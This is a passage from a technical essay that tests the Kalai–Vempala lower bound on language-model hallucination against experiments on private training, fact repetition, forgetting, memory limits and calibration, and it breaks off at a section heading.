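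If we use the missing mass of 0.28 as the monofact rate and leave out the error terms, the bound is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08 for both models. The overconfident model fabricates at exactly this rate, and the spread-out model fabricates six times as often. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts the whole miscalibration, as if all of the error took probability away from unseen statements. If the error adds probability to them instead, the inequality still holds but gives little information about how often the model fabricates.

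The later version of the theorem, which covers prompts, has the same limitation. Kalai and colleagues take the absolute value of the gap at their threshold, so a model that gives too much probability to answers above that threshold can score the same as one that gives them too little.

Spreading probability evenly across all statements can bring miscalibration back to zero. Suppose a model of the town gives each recorded birthday twice the probability of each unrecorded statement. Its miscalibration is about 0.72, and 99.3% of its statements are false. Making all the probabilities equal, as in the model that names residents and dates at random, removes the miscalibration but leaves almost every statement false. Laplace noise doesn't produce such a model, because it randomly leaves some counts higher than others, but the example shows that the size of a model's miscalibration can be a poor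 guide to how often it fabricates.

Miao and Kearns had already written that "strategically directed miscalibration is beneficial", and Ramesh and colleagues supplied the opposite case. However, Ramesh and colleagues plotted only the hallucination rates from their bigram test, so it is unclear whether noise and upweighting miscalibrated the models by similar amounts. In experiments with a known source, it would be easy to add a signed measure by subtracting the source's total probability for the training facts from the model's. This gives +0.20 and −0.20 for the two miscalibrated models of the town.

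### Private training of larger models

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The training set combined about 20,000 ordinary articles with 231 science articles and 124 articles about AI that GPT-J had not trained on. The researchers compared normal training with private training at ε = 16 and ε = 8.

To measure accuracy, they gave the model article titles and scored its text with FActScore. FActScore uses a language model to split a text into single claims and check each one against reference articles, here from Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of claims that the articles support, so even a true claim counts against the model if the articles don't support it.

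The private models scored about 2.5 points lower than the normally trained one on the new science articles, and they also scored lower on the AI articles. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the private models described a video game, while the normally trained model correctly identified AlphaEvolve as a model but got its use wrong. On articles that GPT-J had probably trained on before fine-tuning, the scores were almost the same, at 30.4 without privacy, 29.5 at ε = 16 and 30.6 at ε = 8. Private fine-tuning seems to have made new facts harder to learn, but it doesn't seem to have erased old ones.

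The gap on new articles is small and depends on the measurement. When a DeepSeek model checked the claims about science instead, the scores were 48.6, 47.5 and 46.9 at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model pick its most likely words more often. At a temperature of 1, they were 44.4, 43.9 and 44.5, with no clear difference. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the main checking model, and even less on the private model's text than on the normal model's.

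The two kinds of training differed in batch size and number of passes through the data, as well as in noise. Normal training used batches of 8 examples for 15 passes, and private training used batches of 4,096 for 20 passes, so the normal model received 384 times as many updates. Private training needs large batches to average out the noise, so the comparison is realistic, but it cannot isolate the effect of the noise.

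Private training widened the models' next-token distributions in experiments by Ramesh and colleagues. The smallest set of tokens covering 90% of the probability was larger in private models and grew as privacy became stricter. Ramesh and colleagues compare this to raising the sampling temperature. They propose that the widening, which resembles the spread in the noisy bigram counts, causes the extra hallucinations.

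But the distributions also widened on the older articles, where accuracy did not suffer. The private and normal models' sets of likely tokens overlapped more on older articles than on new ones (0.71 versus 0.62 at ε = 16, where 1 would mean identical sets). Widening apparently does no harm if the right answer stays near the top, which fits the point about direction. The difference in overlap is modest, though, and other differences between old and new articles could also explain the scores.

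Noise may not be the main source of miscalibration in private neural networks either. The usual training method clips gradients, which limits how strongly any one example can change the weights, and then adds noise. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022) tested the two steps separately in classifiers. Removing the clipping but keeping the noise greatly improved calibration, and looser clipping also helped at the same ε. Those experiments compared confidence with accuracy, which is a different kind of calibration from the theorem's. Still, a bigram test with noise alone may leave out an important part of what happens in a transformer.

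Privacy noise can also be added while a model is generating text. *PEARL* studied this in models that consult retrieved documents and found that hallucination correlates with a measure of conflict in the model's knowledge.

### A model private from the start

Google's VaultGemma, with one billion parameters, had private training from the beginning, at ε = 2. Ramesh and colleagues compared its FActScores with those of other small models:

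| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Older Wikipedia articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored below both Gemma models on every set. On science it was level with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles. The comparison does not isolate the effect of private training, because no exactly matched non-private model exists. Gemma 3 had different training data, and Gemma 2, which shared VaultGemma's data mixture, is twice as large.

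The privacy training's benefit appears in tests of copying. *VaultGemma* (2025) gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The test found no memorisation, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model reproduced some passages. VaultGemma copied less, but its text was also less accurate. This would make sense if some of the other models' accuracy came from remembering particular documents, though the comparison can't establish that cause.

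### How often a fact must appear

The last experiment measured how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact despite the noise. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts about places such as "zephyria" and "kaldor", using six sentence patterns for capitals, leaders, currencies, exports, languages and founders. They trained GPT-2 on these facts for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch, with five facts at each frequency.

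The experiment used a pretrained GPT-2, to imitate fine-tuning, and a randomly initialized GPT-2, to imitate pretraining. It tested six noise levels with the same clipping limit. Recall was the probability the model assigned to the right answer when given the start of the sentence, averaged over the five facts at each frequency. A frequency passed if its recall was at least 0.5.

For the pretrained model, the required frequencies were:

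| Noise multiplier | ε | Appearances needed per epoch | Total over 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no privacy | 1 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1,311 | 7 (30 in another sentence) | 105 (or 450) |
| 0.3 | 108 | probably 30 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 13 | more than 60 | more than 900 |
| 1.0 | 6 | more than 60 | more than 900 |

For ε = 1,311, the article gives the pretrained model's threshold as 30 appearances per epoch in one sentence and 7 a few lines later. Neither sentence mentions ε = 108, but the figure of 30 most likely belongs there, because the thresholds would then rise with the noise. Ramesh and colleagues also describe a stark gap between the pretrained model and the randomly initialised one, which needed 30 appearances at ε = 1,311, and there would be no gap if both needed 30. At stricter privacy levels, the randomly initialised model learned nothing even at 60 appearances per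 epoch.

The models failed because clipping and noise made training harder. The formal guarantee cannot explain these failures. There were 30 invented answers, so a model that had learned only the list would guess correctly about one time in 30. Even the strictest setting, ε = 6.4, allows a single example to raise that chance by a factor of about 600, which is more than enough to reach certainty. At ε = 1,311, the guarantee has no practical effect.

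The sizes of the gradients and the noise make this plausible. An average batch had 64 examples, and clipping limited each example's gradient to a length of 1, so the summed gradient had a length of at most about 64. If Ramesh and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, it had about 85 million weights outside the frozen embeddings. Noise of 0.1 on each weight then has a total length of 0.1 × √85,000,000, or about 920. Because the noise is random, it partly averages out over many steps, but the whole run had only about 136 steps, since one epoch contained 580 sentences. A fact with 60 copies per epoch appeared six or seven times in a typical batch, and a fact with one copy appeared in about one batch in nine.

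Larger batches would strengthen the signal without adding more noise to each step. VaultGemma, trained with batches of about 500,000 examples, learned many facts at ε = 2, where this small GPT-2 would presumably have learned none. The thresholds in the table therefore apply to this setup, not to private training in general. They are also approximate, because there were only five facts per frequency and large jumps between frequencies.

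Missing mass has little to do with these results. Every tested fact was in the training data, and only 5 of the 580 sentences in an epoch (0.9%) were monofacts. Yet with enough noise, the model could not recall even the facts it had trained on 900 times. Recall here also differs from free generation, because a model with low recall might write something vague instead of a false name. Ramesh and colleagues also distinguish failing to learn a fact from hallucinating.

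## Counting appearances fact by fact

The monofact rate is a single number for a whole training set, so we can't tell from it how many times a particular fact must appear before a model can recall it. Ramesh and colleagues measured such thresholds under privacy noise. Other researchers, without adding noise, have varied how often or how heavily models train on individual facts. They did not compute monofact rates, but their results help separate errors due to missing mass from errors with other causes.

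### Errors about facts in the training data

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, list three reasons why a model might state something false. The model may never have trained on the fact, may have trained on the fact without memorising it, or may have memorised a falsehood from its data. They studied the second case.

Their data came from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores facts as triples, such as an album, the relation "track" and a song title. Each triple appeared once per pass through the data. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, for up to 200 passes on the smallest dataset of more than 6.5 million triples. To test a model, they gave it the first two parts of a triple and had it generate the third, so their error rate is a form of prompted inaccuracy.

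Even the largest model with the longest training was wrong about 5% of the time on facts from its own training data. On facts left out of training, every model was wrong at least half the time. The rate was not close to 100% because some of those facts can be guessed. Models needed 20 or more passes to get near their lowest error rate on the training facts. With the same model size and number of passes, a larger set of facts led to more errors.

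When the model always picked its most likely answer, errors on training facts fell from about 5% to 1.5%. But many questions have several right answers, such as a paper's authors, and the model then gave fewer of them. This is another case where overconfidence reduced errors but also reduced variety.

The experiment also shows that "appearing once" can mean having one copy in the data or being seen once in training. A triple with one copy in the data is seen 200 times over 200 passes. The monofact rate counts copies in the data, but learning depends on how often the model sees the triple in training.

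### How many biographies a model needs

In Hron and colleagues' data, repeating a fact meant repeating the same text. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, repeated facts in new wording. They invented people with unique names and six attributes, including a university and an employer. For each biography, their program picked a person, chose one of 20 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffled the sentences. They reserved five more patterns per attribute for testing, so a model could not succeed by reciting a text. They trained their main model, which had 44 million parameters, from scratch on about two million biographies of 64,000 people, or roughly 32 per person.

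The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was overall. It then stopped improving for a while, and during this plateau it predicted attributes no better than someone who knew the overall frequencies but nothing about any individual. Only afterwards did it start to link people with their attributes. Across different numbers of people, the end of the plateau closely followed

training steps before recall begins ≈ 0.43 × (number of people)^0.81

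Each step used 128 biographies. With 64,000 people, the plateau ended after about 3,400 steps, when the model had trained on nearly seven biographies per person but could still recall almost nothing about these people. Only about 0.1% of those biographies would have been monofacts, so the Kalai–Vempala bound, once its error terms are subtracted, would allow a hallucination rate of zero. But a model generating biographies freely at this stage would combine names and attributes more or less at random, so nearly all its biographies would be false.

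Much of the plateau apparently comes from learning how to look up a person by name, a skill the model can then use for everyone, so the plateau does not mean that every fact needs seven exposures. Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns of a partly trained model, which determine how it draws on earlier words, and imposed them on a new model. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

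A few very common people can help a model learn this skill sooner. Zucchet and colleagues gave the person at rank i a probability proportional to i^(−α), so α = 0 makes everyone equally common and a higher α makes the distribution more unequal. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. However, the rare people then had fewer biographies, and the model learned about them more slowly. Miao and Kearns cite these results as evidence for the faster learning in their own models.

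In another run, the model did badly on people who appeared several times. The training data included 8,000 "celebrities", each eight times as common as each of 120,000 other people. By the end of training, the model had seen about 89 biographies of each celebrity and about 11 of each other person. It was reliably right about the celebrities but only about 50% accurate about the others. Of some two million biographies, only about 20 would by chance have been of people who appeared exactly once, so the monofact rate was practically zero.

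Zucchet and colleagues also tried training on a small group of people before training on everyone. With 128,000 people in total, this raised final accuracy to 95%. A model trained on only 83,000 of them reached 98% accuracy on that group, equivalent to 63% across all 128,000. Training on a small group first resembles the early repetition that reduced fabrication in Miao and Kearns's GPT-2 models. But those models were already pretrained and could probably look up names, so a shorter plateau may not explain their improvement.

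### Confident errors about unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, its guesses about them were spread as broadly as its guesses about the people it had trained on. Shortly afterwards, as it began to recall the people in the training data, it also became confident about the unseen ones.

Confidence about unseen people increases the model's loss but hardly changes how often it is wrong. The biographies use 200 universities, so a model that spreads its guesses evenly is right one time in 200, and its loss is ln 200, or 5.3. If it puts 90% of its probability on one arbitrary university, it is still right about one time in 200, but its average loss rises to about 7.6. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about people from its training data, so a detector could catch some of these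 errors.

The Kalai–Vempala bound does not cover these errors, even though they concern unseen people. The source described only people in the training population, and with about 32 biographies each, practically all of them had appeared. The held-out people had zero probability under that source, so a calibrated model writing freely would never mention them.

### What remains of a single example

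Measuring the effect of one appearance requires two training runs that differ in a single example. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows in a batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. One version of the passage was about Jimmie Nicol, a real person named four times elsewhere in the training data. Another was about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington, who appeared nowhere else. A third was random characters, and a fourth condition left the batch unchanged. They ran each condition with eight random seeds, for a total of 32 runs.

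Speck and Shepard isolated the passage's effect by comparing models trained on it with models trained on the other fluent passage. Fifty steps later, the models trained on the passage had a lower loss on it in all eight seeds, by 0.039 for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. That is about 4% more probability per token, which is measurable but far too little for the models to recite the passage.

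At the end of training, they found no reliable difference for either passage. The evidence for forgetting is stronger for the invented person, because the experiment could reliably detect a final difference as small as 0.025, well below the initial gain of 0.039. For the real person, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.079, so even the full initial gain could have gone undetected.

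The example did change the weights. The final distance between a model with a replaced row and its counterpart without one was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. But the random characters moved the weights about as far as the fluent passages did, so the size of the shift did not depend on the text's content.

The result comes from one pair of passages and a measure that Speck and Shepard added after planning the study. They also placed the passage only 2% of the way through training, when the model had learned little and had more than 9,000 steps left to forget it. A monofact near the end of training might have a larger effect on the final model. The monofact rate doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on how often facts appear, not when. Zucchet and colleagues describe earlier work in which each exposure made a fact slightly more probable and the gain then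 faded gradually. If that pattern holds, the spacing of a fact's appearances may matter as well as their number.

### Losing facts after learning them

Later training can also damage recall of facts that a model has learned well. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, accuracy on the original people fell sharply within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new data reduced the damage. Fine-tuning on rare people from the original data did not cause the same collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

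In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. They taught it invented facts about people's birth years, death years, majors and universities. They then fine-tuned it on questions, and in some runs every fact about one attribute in those questions was new to the model. Accuracy on facts it already knew about that attribute fell by more than half compared with fine-tuning on known facts alone.

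The two studies disagree about the cause of the forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the forgetting in a small network without attention. They conclude that new facts overwrite stored ones. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name, and that adding a few known facts at the end of training restored much of the accuracy. The recovery suggests that many of the old facts were still stored but the model had stopped retrieving them. Both processes may occur. In either case, the model makes errors about facts it once recalled, although their frequency in the original data has not changed.

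### Competition between facts

Frequent facts can also interfere with questions about less frequent ones. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label has a stronger link to Clapton in the training data.

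They tested this idea with 50 pairs of fictional people. Suppose Mina and Ivo are one pair, both linked to two institutions, Bramley and Fenwick. In the most unequal version, the training text links Ivo with Bramley 28 times and Mina with Bramley twice, and the numbers are reversed for Fenwick. Each person always has 40 sentences, and those not used for these links state a neutral fact.

The test prompt describes both people and says that both are linked to the same institution. Other facts in the prompt show that Mina is the right answer. Replacing Bramley with Fenwick should therefore make no difference. Tong and colleagues measured how much more the model favoured Ivo when the prompt named Bramley, using the average log-probability per token of each name:

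| Model | 2 vs 2 appearances | 15 vs 2 | 28 vs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

They reloaded the original model for each version and trained only its last four layer blocks, for two passes. The preference grew as exposure became more unequal in all nine combinations of model and random seed, though the effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama. The largest shift in Ministral multiplied the odds in Ivo's favour by about 1.8 per token.

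Every link between a person and an institution appeared at least twice, so none was a monofact at any level of exposure. The prompt also contained everything needed for the right answer. Any errors this could cause are unrelated to missing mass. However, a shift in preference doesn't necessarily change the answer, and choosing between two supplied names is easier to control than free generation. The result still points to a possible drawback of upweighting, since a fact with many extra copies might also influence answers to questions about other people.

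### Errors from limited memory alone

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, first posted in February 2026, removes missing mass from the problem. A model scores each string it receives from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be on a list of facts. Every string not on the list counts as false, so there are no unseen truths. Even when training supplies the whole list as often as needed, the model can still make errors because it has too little memory.

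The theory applies when facts are a tiny share of all possible strings. To see why limited memory leads to false acceptances, imagine a random yes-or-no test for strings. The chance that it accepts all n facts is 1 in 2^n, so identifying a test that does so takes about n bits of memory, or one bit per fact. That test still accepts half of all false strings. Each further bit per fact halves the share again:

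share of false strings accepted = 2^(−bits of memory per fact)

With 2 bits per fact, the share of false strings accepted is 25%, and with 10 bits it is about 0.1%. The paper proves that a model making the best use of its memory gives the same high score to all facts and to this share of the false strings, and gives the rest zero. No cut-off on the score can then separate the accepted falsehoods from the facts.

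Rejecting some true facts saves memory. For a yes-or-no decision, accepting every fact and only 1% of false strings takes 6.6 bits per fact. With false strings still accepted 1% of the time, accepting 90% of the facts takes 5.5 bits per fact, and accepting half takes 2.3. A model with little memory must therefore accept more false strings or reject more true facts.

In the experiment, the facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Small transformers with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters trained on all the facts at every step, together with an equal number of new random strings labelled as false. The loss included a weight w for the facts:

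loss = w/(w + 1) × (average of −ln(score) over facts) + 1/(w + 1) × (average of −ln(1 − score) over false strings)

Some false strings scored as high as the facts, and the paper reports "a sharp rise in hallucination" as w increased from 0.25 to 8. Its memory figures suggest a moderate rise between w = 1 and w = 4. In runs where facts made up 0.3% of the possible strings, the losses corresponded to at least 1.61 bits per fact at w = 1 and 1.31 bits at w = 4. By the formula above, the share of false strings scoring as high as the facts would rise from about 33% to 40%.

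A larger model can still have this problem, because the memory it uses for particular facts can be far smaller than its size suggests. The paper also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 real ISBNs or random 13-digit numbers. Training changed only a small add-on with about 100,000 or 200,000 parameters. In one run with ISBNs, the model stored about 3.4 bits per fact, enough to reduce false acceptances to 9% at best.

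### Why heavier weighting had opposite effects

Giving facts more weight increased errors in this experiment, whereas upweighting reduced fabrication by about 40% in T5-small. The results don't conflict, because recognising facts and writing text are different tasks.

A recogniser is trained on strings that include false ones labelled as false, and it scores strings it is given, whereas a language model ordinarily trains without such labels and generates its own strings. Their error rates also measure different things. Suppose a recogniser checks all 365 possible dates for a person's birthday and accepts the right one along with 33% of the wrong ones, or about 120. A program that printed one of the accepted dates at random would be wrong 99% of the time. A model that writes mostly birthdays it has memorised could have a much lower hallucination rate with the same recognition errors.

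The weights also work differently. A recogniser's scores do not have to add up to 1, so more pressure to accept facts can raise the scores of facts and falsehoods together. A text generator's probabilities do have to, so any extra probability for a repeated fact must come from other statements, including false ones. The weight w also applies to all facts equally, while upweighting favours some examples over others.

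Limited capacity could still matter for upweighting. If a language model can't store all the facts in its training data, extra copies of some might help it retain those at the expense of the rest. Miao and Kearns's experiment doesn't test this, because the biographies probably did not fill T5-small's capacity.

### Unseen facts and unretained facts

A model may be wrong about a fact because the fact never appeared in its training data, or because it appeared and the model did not retain it. The Kalai–Vempala bound covers fabrication due to unseen facts, provided that the source could have stated them. It does not account for facts that appeared but were not retained, which can raise fabrication far above the minimum it sets.

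The invented town shows how large this addition can be. Its training data gives Ada's birthday four times, Bruno's three times, and Carla's, Dev's and Elin's once each. Suppose a model retains only birthdays that appear a certain number of times. It gives the retained birthdays their combined probability under the source and spreads the rest evenly over all possible dates for everyone else. Such a model is perfectly calibrated whatever the threshold:

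| Appearances needed | Birthdays retained | Probability spread over guesses | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five recorded | 0.28 | 28% |
| 2 or 3 | Ada's and Bruno's | 0.40 | 40% |
| 4 | Ada's | 0.65 | 65% |
| 5 or more | none | 1.00 | 99.7% |

The monofact rate is 0.30 in every row, and so is the bound before its error terms. The fabrication rate in the top row is slightly lower because the missing mass is 0.28. Any fabrication above 28% comes from birthdays that were in the training data.

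A model may get a fact wrong because it never saw the fact in training or because it saw the fact but didn't retain it. New data can supply an unseen fact, but more training on the same data cannot. More exposures, more memory or better-timed repetition may fix an unretained one. Searching the training data for the fact would show which problem the model has, but this is difficult when the fact can be worded in many ways.

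### One appearance or too few

The theorem uses monofacts to estimate the missing mass and doesn't assume that models forget them. Kalai and Vempala's memorising model retains every one.

Results from Zucchet et al. and Hron et al. show that two appearances are not always enough for a model to learn a fact. The number it needs varies with the model's size, the data and the training schedule.

This makes repetition a stronger rival explanation for Miao and Kearns's transformer results, because extra copies bring a fact closer to the number of appearances the model needs to learn it. An experiment could measure the effect of repetition alone by comparing a dataset with two copies of every fact to one with 20 copies of the same facts, using the same number of passes over each. Both datasets have a monofact rate of zero and omit the same facts, so any difference in fabrication would have to come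 from how well the model learned the facts in its data.

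## How closely the measurements match the bound

The Kalai–Vempala bound sets a minimum, and facts that a model trained on but did not retain can push its fabrication rate well above it. A close match between the measured rates and the bound would therefore be a coincidence. Putting the experiments' numbers into the formula still shows which experiments could have contradicted the bound. Few could, because some samples were too small and some models were so badly calibrated that the bound allowed any fabrication rate, even zero.

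### The error terms in each experiment

The bound subtracts three things from the monofact rate: miscalibration, a rarity term 3e^(−m)/δ and a sampling term √(6 ln(6/δ)/n). If we set miscalibration to zero, the rest of the formula gives the minimum for a perfectly calibrated model. At δ = 0.05 the results are:

| Experiment | Examples | Monofact rate | Sampling term | Rarity term | Minimum if calibrated |
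|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first version | 5,000 | 80% | 0.08 | about 0 | 72% |
| Films, PNAS | 10,000 | 100% | 0.05 | about 0 | 95% |
| Biographies | 10,000 | 15.5% | 0.05 | about 0 | 10% |
| Biographies | 10,000 | 27.65% | 0.05 | about 0 | 22% |
| Biographies | 10,000 | 31.4% | 0.05 | about 0 | 26% |
| Statements in a Gemini prompt | 1,000 | 90% | 0.17 | about 0 | 73% |
| Person, food and place facts | 200 | any | 0.38 | 5.2 | none |

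The rarity term is negligible when a fact has many parts. In their first version, Miao and Kearns used 20,000 true film records. A record could take a trillion forms even if each of its first four items had only 1,000 choices. Each of the million true statements behind the Gemini experiment ended in a random 16-byte string, which alone has 2^128 possible values.

The last row is the bigram test in which Ramesh and colleagues compared upweighting with noise. They made 2,000 of 25,000 possible statements true, so there were only 11.5 false statements for each true one. With a rarity term of 5.2, the bound is negative whatever the monofact rate and calibration. Lowering the confidence level hardly helps, because even with a monofact rate of 100% and perfect calibration, the bound excludes nothing unless we accept about a 37% risk that it fails.

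More training examples would not solve this, because the rarity term does not depend on n. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 1,200 false statements for each true one. With 2,000 true facts, that means 2.4 million possible statements, which would require about 134 people, 134 foods and 134 places instead of 40, 25 and 25.

By contrast, any experiment with an invented source can avoid the sampling term. The term allows for error in using the monofact rate to estimate the missing mass, but someone who built the source can calculate the missing mass exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the facts that the sample lacks. Das and Srivastava write the bound with the missing mass in place of the monofact rate and no sampling term. The term is also a worst case. By a standard approximation, the typical gap between the monofact rate and the missing mass is no more than 1/√n, which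 is one percentage point for 10,000 examples, while the bound allows for five.

### The film sweep

In the PNAS version of the film experiment, fabrication rose from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%. If we treat the rise as a straight line, we can work out how much miscalibration the bound needs at each point:

| Monofact rate | Fabrication | Least miscalibration the bound allows |
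|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.45 |

Miao and Kearns plot miscalibration as curves without giving values, but we can estimate it from how a bigram model works. The model gives zero probability to any record containing a pair of neighbouring items that never appears in the sample. Most records missing from the sample contain such a pair, because they name a film or a person that the sample never mentions. The source gives these records nearly all of the missing mass, so the model's miscalibration is nearly as large as the missing mass or larger, as it is for a model that only copies its training data.

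This makes the real miscalibration more than twice what the table requires. It is roughly 0.2 instead of 0.05 at a monofact rate of 20%, and close to 1 instead of 0.45 at 100%. Subtracting it from the monofact rate gives a lower bound of about zero at every point of the sweep, so practically any fabrication rate would have satisfied the bound. The bigram models' results are therefore consistent with the theorem but hardly test it, although the first version of the study concludes that they "validate" it.

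All of these models give zero probability to people they never trained on, so the minimum is about zero for each of them, regardless of how many previous items the model uses. When Das and Srivastava moved from one previous item to three or four, new statements went from common to rare. The theorem doesn't explain why one of these models fabricates more than another.

The theorem counts statements to which the model assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the measurement may not. Its logarithmic bins run from 0.9 to 1, from 0.81 to 0.9 and so on downwards, and none of them contains zero. If the program left these statements out, it would have missed the bin with the largest error. The formula halves the sum of the differences, so if the model was overconfident in all the remaining bins, they would account for only half of the missing mass.

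In that case the measured miscalibration at a 100% monofact rate would be about 0.5. Subtracting this from the monofact rate also gives about 0.5, which matches the measured fabrication rate, so the bound would look almost exact for a reason unrelated to the theorem. The height of the published curve at its right-hand end would show whether the program counted the zeros. It would be near 1 if the program did and near 0.5 if it did not.

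Unless the PNAS experiment drew on a much larger set of films than the first version, its highest monofact rates did not come from independent draws, and the bound does not apply to them. Ten thousand independent draws from 20,000 equally common records give an expected monofact rate of 61%, and unequal frequencies lower it. For the 5,000 draws in the first version, the highest expected rate is 78%, which fits the reported 80% if that figure is rounded. Averaging even 99% with 10,000 draws would require about a million equally common records.

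### Where the slope of one half comes from

Miao and Kearns mention a "factor-0.5 slope" without deriving it. It appears to be the observed ratio of fabrication to monofacts, since 50% fabrication at 100% monofacts gives 0.5. The figures in the first version, 45% fabrication at 80% monofacts, give 0.56.

The theorem does not imply a slope of 0.5. At fixed miscalibration, the bound rises one for one with the monofact rate. The bound is an inequality. If it were an equality and miscalibration rose half as fast as the monofact rate, the slope would be 0.5.

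The overlap between records is a simpler explanation. Suppose a sample contains only monofacts, in groups of k records that share a director and nothing else. When the model reaches the director, it continues with the right record one time in k, so it fabricates at a rate of 1 − 1/k. Pairs give 50%, groups of three give 67% and groups of eight give 88%. A mixture of large groups and records that share nothing can also average 50%.

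Miao and Kearns decided against fitting coefficients to the bound because the values varied with the model and the data. The sweep also has a more basic problem, which is that miscalibration and the monofact rate rise together. Suppose that measured miscalibration is always half the monofact rate and that fabrication is too. Then each of these equations fits the data perfectly:

- fabrication = monofact rate − miscalibration
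- fabrication = 0.5 × monofact rate
- fabrication = miscalibration

More miscalibration lowers fabrication according to the first equation but raises it according to the last, and no amount of data from such a sweep could distinguish between them. The upweighting runs do change miscalibration at a fixed monofact rate, but a coefficient fitted to them would depend on which statements received the extra confidence, so it would not apply if the model were miscalibrated in another way.

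### The biographies

A transformer assigns some probability to people who don't appear in its training data, so it can be much better calibrated than a bigram model, and the minimums in the first table could matter for it. Comparing its fabrication rates with those minimums requires absolute rates, but the PNAS text mostly gives relative changes for the biographies.

The largest reported reduction in fabrication, up to 62%, was in samples with a Pareto shape parameter of 2.0, which probably had 31.4% monofacts. A calibrated model would fabricate at least 26% of the time on those samples. If the model fabricated more than 68% of the time before upweighting, it could have achieved the whole reduction while perfectly calibrated. If it started at 50%, it ended at 19%, and the theorem requires a miscalibration of at least 0.07. That is small for a model fine-tuned on 10,000 texts, so the bound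 would probably not have been violated in this case either.

The closest agreement between a measurement and a bound comes from a different inequality. Das and Srivastava proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ share of new statements × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of new statements, meaning those that aren't in the training data. For the biographies, K is 10,000. Names and majors alone combine in 17.4 million ways, so at δ = 0.05 at least 98.8% of new statements must be false. Including the other attributes raises this to practically 100%. In the bigram replication, the two rates were exactly equal.

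Das and Srivastava concede that this "might have been expected beforehand", since a random combination of a name, a date and an employer is almost never true. Their inequality is tight because it starts from the share of new statements, which researchers must measure first. Kalai and Vempala attempt the harder task of calculating from the training data alone how much a calibrated model must fabricate.

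Das and Srivastava also convert their result into a bound based on missing mass. Unlike the original, this bound doesn't require unseen statements to share the same expected probability, but it divides the missing mass by K + 1. With 10,000 true biographies and a missing mass of 0.30, a perfectly calibrated model must fabricate at least three times in 100,000 statements, a rate too low to distinguish from zero in an experiment.

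For the 200-example test, their first inequality gives a usable result where the Kalai–Vempala bound gives none. At δ = 0.2, the inequality requires at least 60% of the model's new statements to be false. At δ = 0.05, it sets no minimum, because 8% of the statements missing from the sample could be true.

### The constants in the prompted theorem

For 10,000 examples, the prompted theorem subtracts 0.90 from the singleton rate. That figure is for 99% confidence, and the supplement to the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues gives a general form for any failure probability γ:

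correction = 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N

At 95% confidence, the correction is still 0.80. An experiment needs about 5.5 million examples to reduce it to 0.05, whereas the sampling term in the 2024 bound reaches 0.05 with about 11,500.

Most of this difference comes from rounding rather than from prompts. The proof in the supplement first obtains two separate corrections:

- 4.42 × √(ln(10/γ)/N), because the singleton rate is only an estimate of the missing mass
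- √(2 × ln(3N/γ) × ln(6/γ)/N), because a model might guess unusually well on prompts missing from the training data

For 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the two corrections are 0.10 and 0.11, which add up to only 0.21. Kalai and colleagues then replace the smaller logarithms with the largest one, which merges everything into a single expression but nearly quadruples the total. The increase is harmless for a corpus of billions of examples, but it makes the theorem useless in a laboratory experiment.

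With the unrounded terms, the theorem could apply to the biographies. At a singleton rate of 31.4%, a calibrated model would have to answer about 10% of prompts wrongly, or slightly less after subtracting the term for the number of wrong answers. The published measurements of prompted inaccuracy don't test this. The theorem concerns answers sampled from a model's probabilities, for prompts that occur as often as they do in the source. Miao and Kearns scored the most likely completion instead, and their accuracy results suggest that the prompts favoured people in the training data.

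### A bound computed from the training sample

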